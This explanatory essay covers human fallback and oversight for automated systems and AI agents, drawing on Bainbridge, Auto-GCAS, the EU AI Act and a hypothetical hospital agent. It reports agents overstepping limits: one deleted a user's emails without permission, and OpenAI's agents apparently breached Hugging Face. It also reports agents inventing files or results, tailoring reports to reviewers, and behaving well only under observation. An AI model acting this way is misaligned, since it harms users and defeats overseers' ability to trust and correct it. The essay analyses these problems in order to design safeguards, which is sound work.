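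Commenters also suggested why the agent had ignored her first instruction. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in its working memory. When the inbox filled that space, the program condensed the earlier conversation and may have lost the instruction. This explanation is plausible, but Tom's Hardware attributes it to the commenters, not to an investigation. The failure also had a human side. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained Yue's trust. Parasuraman's volunteers also checked a computer less when it had behaved consistently.

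In the third case, people intervened only after the harm was done. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had its systems broken into from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. It then moved to contain them, according to a technical report it published in August. The dates don't show whether anyone at OpenAI could have noticed sooner.

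### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents can take harmful actions that testing didn't reveal and that a person can't detect from the final output, so someone has to watch them as they work. But hours of routine approvals wear down that person's attention, and their skills fade for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

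Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback effect that was absent from Bainbridge's factories. A chlorine controller behaves the same whether or not the night shift tests the water, but developers often train AI models on people's reactions to their output. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, and the developer counts this as a success, training may produce more confident summaries with fewer details that invite questions. The model would then have adapted to poor supervision in a way that makes supervision worse.

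This is a position paper with no new data, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. The claim that people approve without reading is well supported, including by the later experiment with planted commands. The evidence for lasting damage to skill comes mostly from other kinds of work, such as the Polish colonoscopies, and from a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot. Those people were using AI, not supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential" and don't present a case of it happening.

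Samir Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the two papers are not fully independent. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which gives them a particular reason to care about agents that nobody stopped, but this doesn't affect the logic of their argument.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It answers that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Anthropic's experienced users had clearly changed how they worked, though evidence that the new way catches more errors is missing.

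Mitchell and colleagues address another objection, that better tools will solve the problem by explaining what the agent is doing. They agree that tools can help but note that explanations take attention to read, may be wrong and can make people trust a bad answer. Their reply is strongest when the agent writes the explanation and weaker when a tool draws on an independent record, such as a list of every file that changed.

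### Do the old lessons apply?

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so unlike earlier technology that safety has to be "reinvented from scratch". They think the AI industry has many of the usual conditions for disaster, such as constant rush, poor internal controls and a habit of treating human problems as technical ones. One of their examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. Its developers used the cost of past treatment as a measure of need. Black patients had spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers had been concerned about bias but didn't see that this choice would cause it. The mistake didn't involve advanced intelligence, and an older kind of safety review might have found it.

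Researchers have also begun to apply older theory to agents directly. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) studies experienced developers working with their usual agents, starting from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's framework of supervisory control.

Others think that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is a new problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Kroll and colleagues criticise, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such a system might behave well while it was weak or under observation because this served its own goals. People could then infer little from its good record about what it would do later. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI raised the more practical concern that people may be unable to judge work that is beyond them. They studied a version of this problem by training stronger AI models on the answers of weaker ones. The stronger models usually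 did better than the weaker ones, but not as well as when they were trained on correct answers. The experiment concerned training, so it doesn't show how well a person could supervise a stronger system at work.

The two sides are partly talking about different failures. An overseer may miss a problem because they aren't looking closely enough, or because even close examination wouldn't reveal it. Most of the evidence so far concerns the first kind of failure. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and Yue recognised at once what was happening to her inbox. Research on vigilance, complacency and the design of controls describes these failures well, even though none of it was about AI agents, so Kroll and colleagues are right that much of the problem is familiar.

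There are early signs of the second kind as well. A developer who relies on an agent to use an unfamiliar programming language may read every line and still miss an error. Bainbridge had already asked in 1983 how a person could check a computer that made better decisions than they did. But the computers she described were better only at particular calculations, which other people in the plant could check later if they had time. If an agent surpassed every available expert across a whole field, nobody could check its work.

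Misleading reports are a stronger reason to think some lessons will need changing. An agent might change its report depending on what its reviewers are likely to check, whereas the waterworks sensor reads too low whether or not anyone tests the water. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents invented files or presented unsupported results when they couldn't complete a task. Engineers protect against a faulty gauge by installing a second one, but a second agent offers less protection if it shares the first one's errors. Organisations use auditors and separate duties to catch people who hide their mistakes. In this respect, overseeing an agent may be more like auditing a contractor than watching a reactor.

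Researchers could help distinguish the two kinds of failure by planting errors in an agent's work and comparing reviewers under ordinary conditions with experts who have plenty of time and know the work contains errors. If the experts catch nearly all of them, the problem is mostly attention and time. If they miss as many as the other reviewers, better working conditions won't be enough. Anthropic's study had no such expert group and used deliberately obvious commands, so it can't show how well people would catch errors that are hard to recognise.

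## Designing human fallback for AI systems

A designer planning a human fallback does better to identify which failures a person could deal with before deciding what that person needs. Screens, training and staffing matter only for failures that leave a person enough time to act. At Knight Capital, for example, no screen would have let anyone stop the trading within a second.

### Sort failures by how fast they do harm

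Bainbridge set out rules for this in 1983, based on how long the process can wait and how much it costs to stop it.

| Situation | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | The system stops itself |
| Stopping is costly, but the process can wait several minutes | A person works out what is wrong and then acts |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | A person buys time with a thoroughly drilled response, and the machine does whatever the person can't fit in |
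| Harm comes within a few seconds, without warning | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |

Bainbridge advises against building a system if engineers can't give it a reliable automatic response to the fastest failures and the harm from those failures would be unacceptable.

She based these rules on reasoning and gave no measurements for the boundaries between them. The rules apply to each failure separately, since most systems have some failures that take hours to do harm and others that take seconds. A company that says "a person is in charge" of the whole system has not considered each failure separately.

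The drilled response is the riskiest of the four. Bainbridge said it requires frequent practice in a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of the system's failures to be sure the drills cover every type. The Lion Air crew, for example, had not learned to recognise a stabiliser that moved in bursts.

### When the machine is the fallback for the person

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is a good example of an automatic response to a fast failure. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a tight turn. Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness in a turn of more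 than 8 G and had less than four seconds to live when the system recovered the aircraft.

Earlier collision avoidance systems only warned the pilot. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), this was not enough because warnings are prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot can't respond to them, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly.

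Auto-GCAS has three design principles, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision comes last because the system can't save pilots who have switched it off. To decide when the system should step in, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up at their own limit of comfort, and rate how anxious they had felt. The system can act only between the moment a pilot would pull up and the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground, an interval the developers call the "nuisance budget". When Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, the main reason the pilots gave for trusting the system was its lack of false alarms.

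Auto-GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure, according to Shapiro. If those tests were typical of real use, the failure rate is probably below about one in 560. The system entered service in late 2014, and the reported number of aircraft it has saved varies with the date of the count. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop it, reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

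These organisations have an interest in the result, but the numbers are plausible. DefenceTalk reports 34 such F-16 crashes, with 24 deaths, from 1992 to 2004, or about 2.6 crashes a year. Ten rescues in under six years is about 1.7 a year, with the system installed on only part of the fleet. Some of the rescued pilots might have recovered without it, but probably not many, because the system activates only after most pilots would have pulled up.

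It helps that the danger is easy to define and that nearly the same manoeuvre is right every time. An AI agent can do harm in many more ways, and there is no equivalent of a terrain map for them. But an engineer can block particular harms in advance, for example by denying the agent permission to delete backups.

### Find a safe state and test it

A safe state is a condition the system can enter by itself and remain in without causing harm while people work out what to do. Even a temporary safe state helps, because it gives the operator more time. At the waterworks, an automatic valve could close the tank's outlet when the dosing pump reached its maximum. The pipes might then hold enough good water for three hours. The operator would have that long to find the fault before the taps ran dry, and the designer would have to plan for what happens after that.

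Stopping a system often doesn't make it safe. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. One stopped driverless taxi is fairly safe, but dozens can block ambulances. At Chernobyl, the emergency shutdown probably helped destroy the reactor. Designers therefore need to test stopping a system in the unusual conditions where someone might do it, as well as during normal operation.

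If a system can't stop safely, the designer can look for a reduced form of operation that it can sustain. An airliner with no speed readings can keep roughly the nose angle and engine power it already had. A database might switch to a read-only mode, in which staff can read records but not change them.

Stopping an AI agent halfway through a job can be dangerous if it has changed some files and not others. Database engineers have long handled this problem with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops before the end, the old data remain in place. Emails and payments can't be protected this way once they have gone out, so they need a check beforehand.

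### Make failures visible

The waterworks controller kept the reading on target by pumping more chlorine, which masked its failure. Bainbridge described this camouflage and recommended that automatic systems also monitor for unusual changes in what they control. An alarm on the pump's rate would have given the operator up to an hour more time. She also argued that computers should fail obviously. People are good at continuing a task when their performance drops a little, but if a computer does that, the person monitoring it may not notice.

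A reduced form of operation can therefore mislead operators unless the system announces it clearly. Similarly, an AI agent that can't complete a task should stop and report the problem instead of quietly finding a substitute. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing this by giving agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether they report that they can't do them.

The operator also needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the failed system. Bainbridge relayed a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to their displays and leave the finer detail to the computer. The equivalent for an AI agent is a log of its commands and file changes, kept by separate software that the agent can't alter. Someone can then check the agent's summary against the log.

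Controls can also show what a system is doing. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes switches that move when the automation changes something. In one design, a button stays down until a connection has been made, which is better than the light at Three Mile Island that showed only the command. In another, a cover opens over the emergency stop button when the system is uncertain. These are early prototypes, not yet shown to work better than ordinary controls. The cover also has a weakness, because it would stay shut if the system were confident but wrong.

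### Write the handover message

When the machine gives up control, it should send one message that answers four questions. What state is the system in? What caused the problem? How much time is left? What can the operator do? At the waterworks it might read:

> The dosing pump has been at maximum for 12 minutes, but the chlorine reading is low and falling. The cause is unknown and could be a pump fault or a false reading. Affected water leaves the tank at 03:40. Closing the outlet protects the town in either case.

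Each of the four parts provides something that operators lacked in an earlier accident. The pilots of Air France 447 saw a list of consequences without the cause, and Knight's staff had no instructions on when to disconnect. These accidents are a reason to include the four parts, but they don't show whether operators do better with them.

The cause is the hardest part to get right. A wrong one could lead the operator to fixate on a false explanation from the start, so the message should separate what the instruments show from what the computer infers, and it should allow "cause unknown" as an entry. The time left is also an estimate and should err on the short side.

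The message will also be of little use if it arrives among a hundred others. Designers should remove alarms that never require action, rank the rest by how soon someone must respond, and group alarms caused by the same fault. Trials of hiding alarms during an emergency have gone badly, so the operator should still be able to open the full list.

### Keep people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. If that is impractical, they need to practice on a simulator. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast reactions.

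Some regulators already set minimum amounts of practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules only require a certain amount of practice, so an operator can work seven uneventful shifts without diagnosing a problem. Reactor operators must also pass a test every year and practise specified emergencies, which comes closer to checking their skill.

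No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies. A 2018 experiment at Delft University of Technology gives this some support. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated small twin-propeller aircraft. Each made 14 practice runs, and in every run an engine or the rudder failed. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times. The other ten practised the same failures in a mixed order, with different timing and wind, and at first knew only that something would go wrong.

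The pilots then faced an unexpected scenario in which one engine slowly lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four of the pilots with predictable training lost control in the air.

The difference is too large to be easily due to chance. However, the practice took only half an hour and the test followed soon afterwards, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last. The benefit also did not clearly carry over to an unrelated problem. The two groups took an average of 118 and 136 seconds to identify a faulty airspeed reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unpredictable practice seems to teach people to use a principle in new circumstances, but they still have to learn the principle that applies.

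The pilots with unpredictable training were also slower to identify rudder failures during practice. An instructor who judged the two methods by performance in training might have chosen the worse one.

### Staff for the bad night and let people stop

A company should base the number of human operators it needs on failures that affect many machines at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. If it can't afford that many operators, it can give each machine a safe state to stay in until one is free, or run fewer machines.

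The people on duty also need permission to stop the system without being punished if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose a stop costs c, a failure costs L, and the operator thinks the chance of a failure is p. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × L > c, or p > c / L

If a stop costs £500 and a failure costs £100,000, the operator should stop the system whenever the chance of failure is above 0.5 per cent. At that threshold, 199 out of 200 stops would turn out to be needless, but the operator would still be right to make them. A manager who counts needless stops against the operator teaches them to wait too long.

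### What has anyone tested with AI agents?

The measures proposed for AI agents have much less direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues list many, including a required check before consequential actions, reviewing related changes together as a batch, enforced breaks, and regular work without AI. They draw these mostly from research on other kinds of automation and don't test them on people supervising agents. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands involved an agent, but it compared people with an automatic check and did not test a better prompt.

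One item on the list is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. Reviewers who miss too many take a break or retrain. This would measure attention directly, but Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Employers could reduce the loss of trust by telling reviewers that errors are planted, revealing each one straight after the review, and making sure that none can take effect. They would also have to avoid ranking employees by the results, or reviewers may start looking for planted errors instead of real ones.

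The closest trial of a changed interface is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which 199 people made decisions with AI advice. Some had to decide on their own before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

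### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, according to the text reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*. The overseer must be able to understand the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. The version on activeMind.legal also requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state".

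These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 and is incorporated in the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as 2 August 2028. Some systems on the market by then have a grace period.

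The Article sets no minimum time between a warning and the moment harm becomes unavoidable. It does not limit how many decisions one person may review in an hour, or how many systems they may watch. It sets a staffing number only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The stop button must bring the system to a safe state, but the Article doesn't say what to do if the system has no safe state.

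The AI Act, as written, leaves the meaning of "effective" oversight open to interpretation. A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight isn't effective if the person has only four seconds, and technical standards may add detail. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, but Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people keep their competence once AI does the routine work. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act requires developers to make people aware of the bias but does not adequately address its causes in the design and the workplace. A tired reviewer with 200 prompts to answer may still be prone to automation bias despite being aware of it.

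### A hospital at night

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants an AI agent to look after its servers overnight. The agent would install updates, restart programs and free up disk space, taking about 500 actions a night. One engineer is on call, asleep at home. The agent might not count as high-risk under the AI Act, but it could cut doctors off from their patients' records.

The hospital first needs to know how quickly the engineer can respond. It runs some unannounced night drills, and finds a median of 20 minutes from the phone ringing to the first correct action. The times are roughly lognormal, with a log standard deviation of 0.6. For only 1 per cent of responses to be late, the time budget must be at least

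20 × e^(2.33 × 0.6) ≈ 81 minutes

The hospital can now sort the failures.

| Failure | Time before harm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The public website goes down | Many hours | The agent stops, and staff repair the site in the morning |
| The disk that stores laboratory results is filling up | 3 hours | The engineer on call |
| An update breaks the prescription system | 15 minutes | Automatic switch to a read-only copy, then the engineer |
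| The agent starts deleting records and backups | Seconds | The agent has no permission to delete either |

The read-only copy is the prescription system's safe state. Nurses can see what each patient should receive, and doctors write new prescriptions on paper. This can't continue for long, because the paper and the screen will gradually diverge, but it should last until the engineer has found the problem.

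Stopping the agent must also be safe. When it moves patient records to a new disk, it copies everything, checks the copy and then switches over in a single step. The old disk stays in use until the switch, so stopping the agent at any moment leaves a complete set of records. The stop control cuts off the agent's access to the servers, so it works even if the agent ignores a message to stop. Both the engineer and the senior nurse on duty can use it.

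A separate monitor, outside the hospital's network, looks up a fictional patient every minute. If the lookup fails, it phones the engineer with the handover message. A phone service also raises the alarm if the monitor goes silent, which is what Bainbridge meant by "alarms on alarms".

Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, about four of this agent's 500 actions would be irreversible. The agent lists these for the morning, when someone awake can review them together. The engineer no longer has to give routine approvals at 3 a.m., when approving without reading would be very tempting.

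The plan still fails if more systems break than one engineer can restore in time. Suppose a storage fault breaks 12 systems, each of which takes ten minutes to restore and must be back within an hour of the engineer starting work. One engineer can restore only six in that hour. Two could restore all 12, so the hospital puts a second engineer on call and decides in advance which systems to restore first. The second engineer can also step in if the first doesn't answer, unless the hospital calls both through a phone system that runs on the broken servers.

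Once a week, an engineer does the night's maintenance by hand. Every month, the team practises on a copy of the servers, with a different fault each time and no hint of what it will be. The hospital records how long people take and updates the 81-minute figure. If practice has become rare and the time has risen to two hours, an automatic fallback will have to handle some failures.

### What it costs, and why people switch safeguards off

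A company that leaves out the cost of the fallback will overestimate what it gains from automation. The hospital might pay £20,000 a year for the second engineer, £30,000 for the standby copies and £10,000 for practice, or £60,000 in total. The agent is still worth having if it saves £150,000 a year in night shifts, but if it saves only £50,000, the hospital would do better to keep its night staff, or to run the agent during the day when engineers are at their desks.

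Keeping up skills can be expensive too. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with an excellent automatic checker must spend about 15 per cent more overall to keep its staff skilled enough to catch half of all errors if the checker fails. Organisations with weaker checkers pay nothing extra, because their staff already need that much skill for their daily work.

A more serious objection is that safeguards slow people down, so people switch them off. Most Claude Code users have at some point switched off some or all of its approval prompts. If a strict safeguard prevents 95 per cent of accidents while it is on, but people leave it on only half the time, it prevents 47.5 per cent overall. A milder one that prevents 80 per cent while it is on, and stays on 95 per cent of the time, prevents 76 per cent overall. These figures assume that people switch off both safeguards at random. If they do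 so mainly when rushed, the strict safeguard may prevent even fewer accidents.

Experience with Auto-GCAS suggests that this problem is manageable. Before deciding when the system should act, its developers measured what pilots would tolerate. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that operational F-16 pilots generally accepted it and trusted it appropriately. The hospital could similarly record how often each type of prompt leads to a refusal, and drop the types that never do unless the action could cause serious harm.

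Removing the off switch would be a mistake, because safeguards can also fail. The pilots of the 737 MAX needed to be able to cut off a system meant to protect them. A better rule for the hospital is that an engineer can override any safeguard immediately, but the override is visible to colleagues and expires at the end of the shift. Otherwise, a permission that someone gave the agent at 2 a.m. for one difficult repair could still be in effect a year later.
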